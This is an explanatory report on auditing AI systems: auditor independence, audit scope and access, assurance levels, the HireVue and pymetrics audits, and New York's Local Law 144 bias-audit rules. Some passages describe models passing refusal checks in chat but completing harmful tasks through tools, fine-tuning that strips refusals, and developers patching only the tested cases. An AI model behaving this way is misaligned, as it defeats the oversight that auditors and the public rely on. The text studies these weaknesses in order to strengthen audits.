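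An auditor needs a criterion before reporting the same figures as a failure. For example, the criterion might be a company policy, named in the contract, that no age group's shortlisting rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. The rate for older applicants is 60 per cent of the rate for younger ones, so the auditor reports a failure and leaves someone else to design the repair. If neither the policy nor the contract mentioned age, the auditor might have no failure to report, but the adviser could still raise the problem.

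Real engagements often combine features from both columns. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* describes how the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside firm in late 2021 to compare its practices with its own ethics principles. The company's internal audit department coordinated the work. As in an audit, the criteria were fixed and the examiner came from outside, but the company had written the criteria.

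An adviser's duty to keep a client's confidence can be uncomfortable. In the Pondering AI podcast episode *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, compares a company's ethics committee to a therapist. His example is Axon, which considered putting Tasers on drones after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Members of its ethics board resigned in protest. Carrier thinks they should have stayed, explained to the chief executive what the plan would mean for staff and customers, and left quietly if they lost the argument. That is a reasonable view of what an adviser owes a client, but it does little for outsiders, because a public resignation is one of the few signs they get that a company has rejected its advisers' advice.

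### Self-review and the rules against it

Self-review becomes a problem for the CV company if the firm that recommended removing graduation dates returns a year later as the auditor. Its staff believe they have solved the age problem, so even honest auditors may test with the same CVs as before and miss that the language model now infers age from the length of a work history or a mention of software that has been obsolete since 1998. If they did find this, they would have to tell the client that their own advice had failed.

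The best-known case in accounting is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. By Carrier's account, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, advised Enron on how to move risks and costs off its balance sheet and then told its own audit partners how to audit the result. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107-204* (2002). Section 201 forbids a firm that audits a listed company to sell it certain other services at the same time, including:

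- bookkeeping
- the design of financial information systems
- valuations
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions
- legal services unrelated to the audit.

An auditor may still sell services that are not on the list, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. Some people would ban all consulting for audit clients, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi found the market regulator's final rules less definitive than the Act about what counts as a non-audit service.

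Certifiers face a broader ban. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from selling management-system consultancy to anyone, including organizations they don't certify. The standard's definition of consultancy, quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, covers writing a client's manuals and giving "specific advice, instructions or solutions". Certifiers may still exchange information with their clients.

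The standard also says that if an organisation related to the certifier has advised a client, the certifier should wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying that client's system. Training slides from the accreditation body IAS (2021) show the same wait for a certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits. The standard calls the wait "a recognized mitigation", so others may be acceptable. Some certifiers use freelance auditors who also work as consultants. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017) says that a person with their own consultancy counts as a related body, so the certifier must apply the two-year wait "or a similar mitigation".

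ForHumanity's rule for AI audits bars its licensed firms from advising and auditing the same client within 12 months, the same period as in the Digital Services Act, and from selling an audit client anything besides the audit. ForHumanity attributes this rule to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but its version is stricter, since the Act lets auditors sell other services that have been approved. A second rule bars advisers and auditors from regularly referring clients to each other. Two firms that depend on each other's referrals could be as lenient with each other as one firm would be with itself.

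The twelve months that ForHumanity requires between advising a company and auditing it may be too short. A company can keep the same risk procedure for years, so the firm that wrote it could return to audit it in the thirteenth month. ForHumanity's rules also bind only the firms that license its criteria.

### Firms that sell both

A firm that both advises and audits can avoid reviewing its own work by never doing both for the same client, as Carrier recommends. Outsiders can't easily tell how many AI firms keep to this. The small vendor Techné AI says it will not review an organisation within 24 months of helping it to set up its AI governance. That policy is clear, but publishing a policy is weak evidence of following it. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify these systems also deals with independence. However,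 it does not cover a consultant who offers an uncertified "ethics audit".

BABL AI describes itself as both an auditor and a consultant. In *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, the firm explains that it first asks prospective auditees whether they have tested their hiring tools enough to qualify for an audit, and guides those that have not. This guidance need not be self-review, since an auditor can tell a company that it must have results for each group of applicants without creating a conflict. A conflict arises if the auditor also explains how to change the model so that the results pass. The certifiers' definition distinguishes explaining a requirement from supplying the solution, which is about the right place to draw the line.

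The interviews suggest that many firms had not drawn such a line in 2022. Outside auditors hoped each job would lead to more work, in both auditing and consulting. Several built models themselves to improve a client's accuracy or fairness figures. Many said they might not be doing "true" auditing, and Schiff and colleagues agreed that most of the external work did not yet meet the usual tests of independence. Emre Kazim of the London firm Holistic AI told Tech Monitor about a similar range of work, from a presentation on good practice to a forensic examination of data and algorithms.

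Even people who argue for strict audits can slip into mixing the roles of auditor and adviser. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professional auditors under official oversight. In their opening example, an auditor discovers that an insurer's software overcharges people in certain parts of town because it relies on old data. The auditor then draws up a plan to fix this and introduces new controls into the insurer's systems, and later audits check compliance. Farley and Lansang do not say who carries out the later audits. If the same firm does, it will be checking its own controls.

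The largest accounting firms know the separation rules well, but they also sell a great deal of advice. Consulting brings in almost half of global revenue at EY, KPMG and PwC and nearly two-thirds at Deloitte, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings*. City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* reported that three of the four were preparing AI assurance services in 2025. The expectation that financial auditors will also advise management dates to the 1980s, according to Mökander. A buyer can avoid the conflict between the two roles by choosing its future auditor at the start and getting advice from a different firm.

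### What the work copies from financial audits

Schiff and colleagues interviewed people between April and August 2022. They approached 100, and the 34 who agreed worked in 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations reviewed other companies' AI, and the other five employed people to review their own.

The work had the three stages of a financial audit. In the planning stage, practitioners agreed on the scope with the client. In the performing stage, they mostly identified risks and tested models, and did less to measure or reduce the risks. In the reporting stage, they nearly always wrote a technical report. They covered a narrow range of subjects, mainly bias, privacy and explainability, partly because regulators emphasised technical risks.

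Most of what the work lacked would have made it useful to outsiders. Almost all the reports were for the client's own use, and publication was largely hypothetical. Practitioners seldom involved the people a system affected. Many had no measure of a successful audit, and some were surprised to be asked about one. A financial auditor can say whether the accounts contain a material error, but ethics auditors had no agreed equivalent.

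The interviews took place before the EU adopted the AI Act, and New York has since made some employers publish their audit results. The researchers also drew part of the sample from their own contacts. The practitioners' admissions are still fairly credible, because people have little reason to invent gaps in their own trade. Schiff and colleagues see the gaps as typical of a young field, and they credit the practitioners with turning vague rules into usable procedures. Their view of the gaps is plausible for work that a law now covers, but a company that commissions a voluntary review can still keep it private.

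### Ethics washing and the case for early advice

Critics use "ethics washing" for ethics work that improves a company's image without changing what it does. Morley and colleagues add the political motive of keeping AI self-regulated and delaying legislation. They also explain that a company can do this without an outright lie, because principles such as fairness are flexible and it can pick the tool whose definition of fairness its product already satisfies. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the audit start-up Parity, told VentureBeat she feared that firms under pressure to grow would sell ethics washing "under the guise of algorithmic auditing".

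In 2021, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's review to get good press. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied this. ORCAA had questioned staff, customers and people who took the tests, but its report contained no analysis of training data or code. The review was sensible as advice about possible harms, but it could not support a general claim that the software was fair.

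Defenders of advice reply that it can change a design before there is anything to audit. Morley and colleagues point out that outside audits usually happen after a system is in use and may already have done harm, and that they tend to examine parts of a system rather than the whole. By the time an auditor can test the CV tool, the company has chosen its data, built the ranking and promised features to customers. An outside adviser may also find it easier to speak up than an employee would. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four of them refused to be recorded, partly because they saw a risk to their position.

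Morley and colleagues propose a division of labour called "ethics as a service", named after the cloud-computing arrangement in which a provider runs the platform and customers build their own software on it. An independent board would write an ethical code with the people it affects, set a procedure, approve a list of tools and regularly audit the company. The company's developers would decide what each principle means for their product, choose tools from the list and publish their reasons. This would make it harder for a company to pick whichever definition of a principle suits it, but it brings back some self-review, because the board would audit the results of its own code and procedure.

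The proposal was also untested. The preprint says that, in theory, sharing out responsibility "will overcome many" of the existing problems. The published version, *Ethics as a Service*, changes "will" to "may". Both versions mention a partial trial at Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre that employed three of the paper's six authors. A fourth author chaired the centre's ethics board.

Later evidence that advice changes products is encouraging but limited. One practitioner in Schiff and colleagues' study said that removing 20 features from a client's model and adjusting its settings had greatly reduced the disparity between groups. Others said clients had begun to keep inventories of their models. These are sellers' accounts of their own successes, and nobody compared their clients with similar companies that took no advice.

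HireVue had decided to begin phasing out facial analysis before ORCAA did its outside review, so the review did not cause the change. Parker attributed the decision to bad press and an internal assessment that the feature's benefit "wasn't enough to justify the concern it was causing". A member of HireVue's advisory board had also resigned, and a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Managers may be more willing to take advice when outside pressure has already made the existing design hard to keep.

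## Setting the terms of an audit and reading its report

Before an audit begins, the company and the auditor agree on what the auditor will test, what she may see and who will read the result. These terms limit what the audit can show, however good the auditor is. People who see only the report have to infer the terms from it, and weak terms usually leave recognisable signs.

### The claim and the criteria

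An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false. If the CV-screening company asks her to confirm that its software is "fair", she has nothing definite to check. A better claim would be that the current version, when screening applications for sales jobs, shortlists women at a rate at least 80 per cent of the rate for men.

The company being audited often writes the claim that the auditor checks. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) reports on pymetrics, which sells screening tests for job applicants. The lead auditor had to give an opinion on pymetrics' assertions about its bias testing, while pymetrics was responsible for the honesty of its documents. This arrangement makes responsibilities clear, but it also lets a company choose a claim that is true but of little use. Signs of a weak claim are a conclusion made of adjectives such as "responsible" and "robust",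 or a precise answer to a question that customers didn't ask.

Whether a claim passes or fails can depend on which criterion the auditor uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and experienced recruiters consider 50 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly those 80 people finds every qualified man and woman. But it shortlists women at only 60 per cent of the rate for men, so it fails the test above. An auditor who chose her criterion after seeing these figures could report either a pass or a fail.

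*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors record their questions, measures and thresholds before they know the results, and that they be free to define the measures themselves rather than check the ones the company prefers. BABL AI noted in 2023 that there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms, and there are still none for auditing frontier models. Two warning signs in a report are a reference to "industry best practice" that doesn't name a document, and a threshold that first appears beside the result that meets it.

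### The system boundary and the period

An auditor can be right about the thing she examined and wrong about the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways in which it happens at AI developers:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model, while the company also runs internal models with wider permissions.
- The audited version has a stricter filter or different instructions from the one that customers use.
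- A model refuses a harmful request in a chat but carries it out in small steps once other software lets it use tools.
- The company guards its public service well but leaves the model files exposed. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards.

The CV company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Its ranking software may treat two groups almost equally when an employer shortlists the top half of applicants, but very unequally when the employer shortlists the top 5 per cent. If the auditor tests one cut-off, her conclusion covers only employers who use it. When an audit's scope is poorly defined, the report names a product but no version, settings or type of customer. A good report also lists what the auditor left out and why, including anything the company refused to show her.

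The period an audit covers matters because an AI system can change the day after the auditor leaves, whereas the books for a past financial year stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and expire when one of them changes. Auditors would review slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases as they come out, and leave the fastest changes to automatic monitoring. At present, many reports give only the date of the report itself, which may be months after the tests.

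### Access by degrees

Companies most often give outsiders black-box access, which means they can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this can reveal a failure but cannot establish that there are none, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Auditors also can't tell which part of the system produced an output. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, they don't know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying cause.

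*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still defends black-box access as the minimum that any informative audit needs, because queries yield evidence about the actual system and do not depend on how it works inside. The two positions are compatible, since queries are good for measuring how often a system does something in ordinary use but poor for finding rare or hidden behaviour, such as a dangerous skill that appears only after the right prompt. For example, thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name will show fairly reliably whether a screening tool reacts to names. Google went further in 2021, when it told EU legislators that there would "always be better methods" than looking at source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

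#### Inside the model

White-box access lets an auditor see a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. She can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output. With these, she can calculate which changes make the model more likely to fail instead of guessing at prompts. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on a freely available model and trying the results on the closed ones.

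An auditor with this access can also train the model further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but training on a small number of new examples can undo much of this and reveal abilities the model still had. This gives the auditor a better estimate of the worst case, which matters if thieves might steal the model or customers can retrain it.

The third use of internal access is to find out what a model represents. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political opinions. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for flattery. Internal access also lets her train a simple classifier to predict from the chatbot's activations whether the user has said they are liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The same method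 could test whether the CV tool infers an applicant's sex. However, the classifier may fail only because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

Auditors can be given many grades of access between queries alone and full access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three levels and matches these to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's general-purpose AI code. An auditor at the middle level might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which lets her estimate its behaviour more precisely than she could by counting answers. Developers have reason to hesitate to share these probabilities, because a skilled outsider can use them to work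 out parts of the model's design.

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually find only obvious weaknesses and have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. However, longer access can delay a launch, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

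#### Data, documents and people

Training data and internal documents help an auditor explain a failure and judge whether the developer acted responsibly. If the CV tool learned from the decisions of recruiters at a single bank, she knows to look for that bank's habits. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. Internal documents also show what the company's own tests found. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI confirmed only that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. An auditor with the full test reports could have checked this herself and seen whether the company had published only the flattering results.

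Interviews with staff show how a procedure works in practice. For example, a policy may require the safety team to approve each release, but an engineer may mention that approval usually comes the day after the release. Interviews support conclusions about the organisation but provide little evidence of how the software behaves, and employees may be guarded if a manager is in the room. A few evaluators now work inside frontier developers with access close to an employee's.

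The main objection to deeper access is that secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. On-site inspection has a precedent in nuclear facilities, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival developers regularly recruit them. These are good arguments for on-site access. Remote access is harder because an interface flexible enough for a serious audit may also reveal enough to reconstruct the model, a problem researchers have not solved.

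A weak report draws conclusions that the auditor's access to the model does not support. An auditor who has tested a model with queries can report that she did not find a dangerous ability, but not that the model lacks one.

### How strong the conclusion is

Accountants offer two strengths of conclusion. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together. For reasonable assurance, they also test the company's controls, trace samples back to the original records and repeat calculations. The wording tells readers which they have got. A limited conclusion for the CV company might run:

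> Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement about its shortlisting rates is materially wrong.

A reasonable one is positive:

> In our opinion, the company's statement about its shortlisting rates is correct in all material respects.

An error is "material" if it is large enough to change a reader's decision. A limited-assurance conclusion means that the auditor made limited checks and saw no sign of material error. Readers in a hurry easily mistake it for a reasonable-assurance opinion, though neither is a guarantee. Auditors who cannot get enough evidence can qualify their opinion or decline to give one. In AI audits, a confident conclusion with no stated level of assurance is a sign that a weak level was chosen, particularly if the methods section lists only interviews and documents.

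### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. Each higher level requires more time and access, and the auditor has to take less on trust. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor still takes on trust | What she might report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says about its training, its practices and its other systems | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
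| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her | We repeated the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure this time |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring equipment works, the hardware is genuine and at least one auditor is honest and competent | We can see all large training runs, and none is undisclosed |
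| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That well-studied encryption holds and nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

These levels don't exactly match the accountants' terms, and they are easy to confuse with the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe only what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions would not call work at AAL-1 an audit.

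They nevertheless call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI", because most outside evaluators in December 2025 did not meet it. Evaluators typically had the same access as any customer, tested a model once and did not examine the company behind it. They consider METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage its work to be among the first audits to reach AAL-1. AAL-2 seemed possible by the middle of 2026 if companies agreed on standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. The newer arrangements for evaluators inside developers provide more access than AAL-1 requires, but AAL-2 also requires the auditor to check the company's claims against direct evidence.

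AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, mainly because the auditor has to know that she has seen everything. An employee can quickly switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret model, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power, and the methods for proving what a set of chips has been doing are still immature. She would also have to monitor continuously without becoming a security risk herself. Engineers have tested a system that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, but only on small models.

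Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Those dates look optimistic even if the technology is ready by then, because AAL-3 also requires accredited auditors, a body that inspects their work and payment from someone other than the audited company. The column on trust is the most useful part of the levels today, because a reader can ask what an auditor assumed even if the report mentions no level.

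### Who may publish

The audited company usually decides who sees the report, because the contract makes it confidential. Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Parity, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. Other companies prefer not to have a report at all. Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, told The Markup that the most common reason she didn't get a job was that lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they couldn't fix.

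Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the board receives the full report and the public receives a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An auditor could also ask for the right to correct the company publicly if it misquotes her. A press release that quotes one sentence of the report and does not link to it is a sign of weak terms.

#### What auditors said they lacked

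The best data on these obstacles come from *Who Audits the Auditors?* by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022). They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 replies to an anonymous survey. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit.

"Who Audits the Auditors?" reports that of 43 auditors asked for a link to their methods, seven gave one, and only four linked to any results. Several cited confidentiality agreements. Yet 82 per cent of those surveyed thought the law should require some disclosure, splitting almost evenly between full publication and key figures only. Secrecy doesn't seem to help an auditor's reputation, since everyone whom several respondents named as "best in class" had published at least one audit. But two of those named, Raji and Buolamwini, co-wrote the study, so its sample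 may have leaned towards people who admire published work.

Access depended on who employed the auditor. None of the in-house auditors reported lacking data or technical access they needed, but 58 per cent of hired outsiders and half of the uninvited auditors did. These percentages are rough, since the survey reached only 16 hired and 11 uninvited auditors. Across all types of auditor, 42 per cent could not get reports of harm to people after launch, and 40 per cent could not get the system's outputs or decisions.

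Auditors most often lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time. About two-thirds could not get one, and 80 per cent had recommended changes that the company did not make. They ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost as the biggest barriers. Most respondents were American, and the exact figures are out of date because the survey took place before New York's hiring law came into force. The pattern is still a good reason to check whether a report lists its recommendations and gives some evidence of what happened to them.

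### HireVue

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In 2019, AI researchers called its use of facial analysis "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of the software at HireVue's request, the ready-made assessments HireVue sold for people at the start of their careers, including university recruits. These assessments scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and drive. The highest scorers went on to an in-person interview, the software rejected the lowest, and a person reviewed the rest.

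ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, dated 15 December 2020, describes the firm's work for HireVue as "an extended conversation". ORCAA read documents, interviewed HireVue's staff and a customer, and asked groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates how the software could fail them. It then arranged the concerns in a grid and, with HireVue, chose the most serious and agreed on steps to address them.

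This method helped uncover a disparity in HireVue's software, which set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began to score these answers automatically, and the gap in referrals closed. ORCAA gives no figures for how those candidates then scored, so it is unclear whether the change helped or hurt them.

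ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also stated that its review was "not a comprehensive audit", that it excluded assessments HireVue builds for individual clients, and that the case was not necessarily typical of the business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case.

HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release on 12 January 2021. It quoted the conclusion but replaced "The" before "assessments" with "[HireVue]", so a sentence about one set of assessments seemed to cover all of them. The release's next sentence identified the set but called it "a representative use case", a description ORCAA had deliberately avoided. According to VentureBeat, readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could check.

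The press coverage was hostile. Engler accused HireVue of misrepresentation, saying it had told the auditors to look only at a very narrow use of the technology, Tech Monitor reported. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single case. She added that HireVue had made the report publicly available and had said in the release which assessments it covered. O'Neil, who could have settled the dispute, said she could not comment, which is a good argument for giving auditors a contractual right to reply.

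The criticism of the publicity was fair, but it was less fair to the audit itself, because anyone who read all eight pages could see the audit's limits.

### pymetrics

In the summer of 2020, a team at Northeastern University audited pymetrics on very different terms. The company claimed that it tested each of its screening models for bias before use and retrained any that failed. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe this claim in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* as one of the company's core assertions about its service. The company's criterion was the four-fifths rule in US guidelines on employee selection, under which no group's pass rate should fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's.

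pymetrics handed over its source code, documentation and representative datasets, and did not know in advance which tests the team would run. The researchers fed the system deliberately biased data to see whether the safeguard would catch it. They also checked whether anything could subvert the safeguard, whether the way the code cleaned its data weakened it, and whether pymetrics used demographic data to train its models, which would be direct discrimination. The web page *Algorithm Audits* sets out these questions and links to the agreements the parties had signed beforehand and a lightly redacted report. The team concluded that the software did what pymetrics claimed.

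pymetrics paid for the work. The *Sponsored Research Agreement* names the company as sponsor and the university as the body that would carry out the project under Christo Wilson, a computer scientist. Because the agreement is public, readers can examine the terms for themselves. They could not do this with ORCAA's contract.

Wilson told HR Brew that his team's audit tested for bias but not for whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would easily pass the four-fifths rule but be useless to an employer. The rule also does little to protect small groups. Alex Vaughan, the company's chief science officer, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that clients had no legal duty to check for bias against very small groups, and that the samples were often too small anyway. The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, feared that correcting a model for combinations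 such as race and sex together might break discrimination law.

A dispute over the audit's independence followed. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* presented the audit at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness in 2021. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. Many members of that research community signed an open letter objecting that the company was advertising a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had paid for and helped write up.

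They were right about the label as academics use it, though not as accountants do. Writing the paper together was the more serious mistake, because an auditor who shares authorship with a client also shares an interest in how the result looks. That mistake does not invalidate the work of the previous summer, when the team had the code and did not share its tests. That work is much stronger evidence on the narrow question of whether pymetrics applied its own rule than ORCAA had for its conclusion about HireVue.

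### A checklist for reading a report

An employer thinking of buying HireVue's software in 2021 could have asked the following questions while reading ORCAA's report. The answers would have helped the employer question HireVue about accents, short answers and candidates who opt out, but they would not have justified telling applicants that an auditor had found the software fair.

| Question | Answer for HireVue |
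|---|---|
| Which claim did the auditor test? | That the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias; ORCAA does not list the advertised claims |
| Against which criteria? | The four-fifths rule for gaps in scores; no pass mark for accessibility or for candidates who opt out |
| Where is the system boundary? | One set of ready-made assessments; a buyer of a custom assessment learns very little |
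| Which period and version? | April and May 2020, with later news of fixes; no version number and no condition that would end the conclusion's validity |
| What could the auditor see? | Documents and people; no analysis of code or training data, though HireVue says it set no limits |
| How strong is the conclusion, and what does it take on trust? | No stated level of assurance; ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on the fixes and on data security |
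| Who controls publication? | HireVue, which at first asked readers to sign a legal agreement |

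## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Local Law 144 requires yearly audits for bias by sex and race, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The city has the longest-running compulsory market for AI audits, so it offers the best evidence of what happens when a law creates one.

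The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, took until April 2023 to finish the detailed rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) contains both the statute and the rule. The department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still referred employers to the same statute and rule in August 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

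### Which employers need an audit

Employers and employment agencies that use the software must ensure it has had a bias audit. The company that sells CV-screening software has no such duty, but its New York customers will probably ask it for an audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies if the job is based at least part of the time in a New York City office, or is fully remote but attached to one. It also applies to employment agencies in the city. Screening at any stage counts, including a first sift of CVs. Searching a bank of old CVs or inviting people to apply does not count, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

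The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase the department interpreted narrowly. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, an employer that gives a CV score 60 per cent of the weight and a recruiter's own reading 40 per cent needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but weights the two equally doesn't, provided the score never overrules the recruiter. Applicants can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

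### The auditor and the published summary

An auditor is not independent if it has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it may not be employed by the employer or the vendor, or hold a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. The vendor may commission the audit and collect the data. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the rule sets no waiting period between selling a company advice and auditing it.

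Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website or link to one there. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool and keep all this online for at least six months after it stops using the tool.

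Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, such as one for a disability, but the rule does not require the employer to offer another process.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Missing notices count as further violations, and the study found it unclear how the city would add them up.

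### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Here is a simple case:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,500 | 360 | 24% | 0.80 |

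The auditor then repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex, so a full report on one tool contains 23 ratios.

A ratio of 0.80 falls exactly on the four-fifths guideline, the rule of thumb that pymetrics used for its own tests. American regulators treat a lower figure as a reason to look further into possible discrimination. But if the applicants in the table are a sample of the people the tool will judge, the ratio has a margin of error. The usual way to find it is to work with the ratio's natural logarithm, whose standard error here is:

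√(0.76/360 + 0.70/600) ≈ 0.057

The numerators are the shares of women and men who were rejected, and the denominators are the numbers selected. Multiplying 0.057 by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.72 to 0.90. The data can't show whether the tool's underlying ratio is above or below the four-fifths guideline, but they do show a difference between men and women, because the whole interval is below 1.00. An employer that reported only "0.80, in line with the four-fifths guideline" would be hiding that difference, which is the firmer finding.

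The rule does not require auditors to publish an interval. The department also let auditors decide how much data makes an audit "statistically significant".

Small groups make the problem worse. In the city's own example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. Even if a tool's true selection rate is 30 per cent for everybody, a group of 50 will fall below four-fifths of that rate by chance about one time in seven. The rule also compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, and in a long table the highest rate is often partly luck.

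Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data if they justify the omission and still report the group's size and rate. This keeps some meaningless figures out of the reports, but people in small groups learn little about how the tool treats them. *Null Compliance* found that published reports omitted 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

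Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers to consult them when deciding how to respond to a bad result. Whether the ratio is above or below 0.80 doesn't determine whether a tool is discriminatory under those laws.

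### Tools that give scores

The CV company's software ranks applicants and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off. For tools like this, the auditor finds the applicants' median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. The impact ratio is one group's share divided by the highest group's share. In the city's example, an employer scores 168 people for "culture fit". The median is exceeded by 54.3 per cent of the men and 44.7 per cent of the women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.82.

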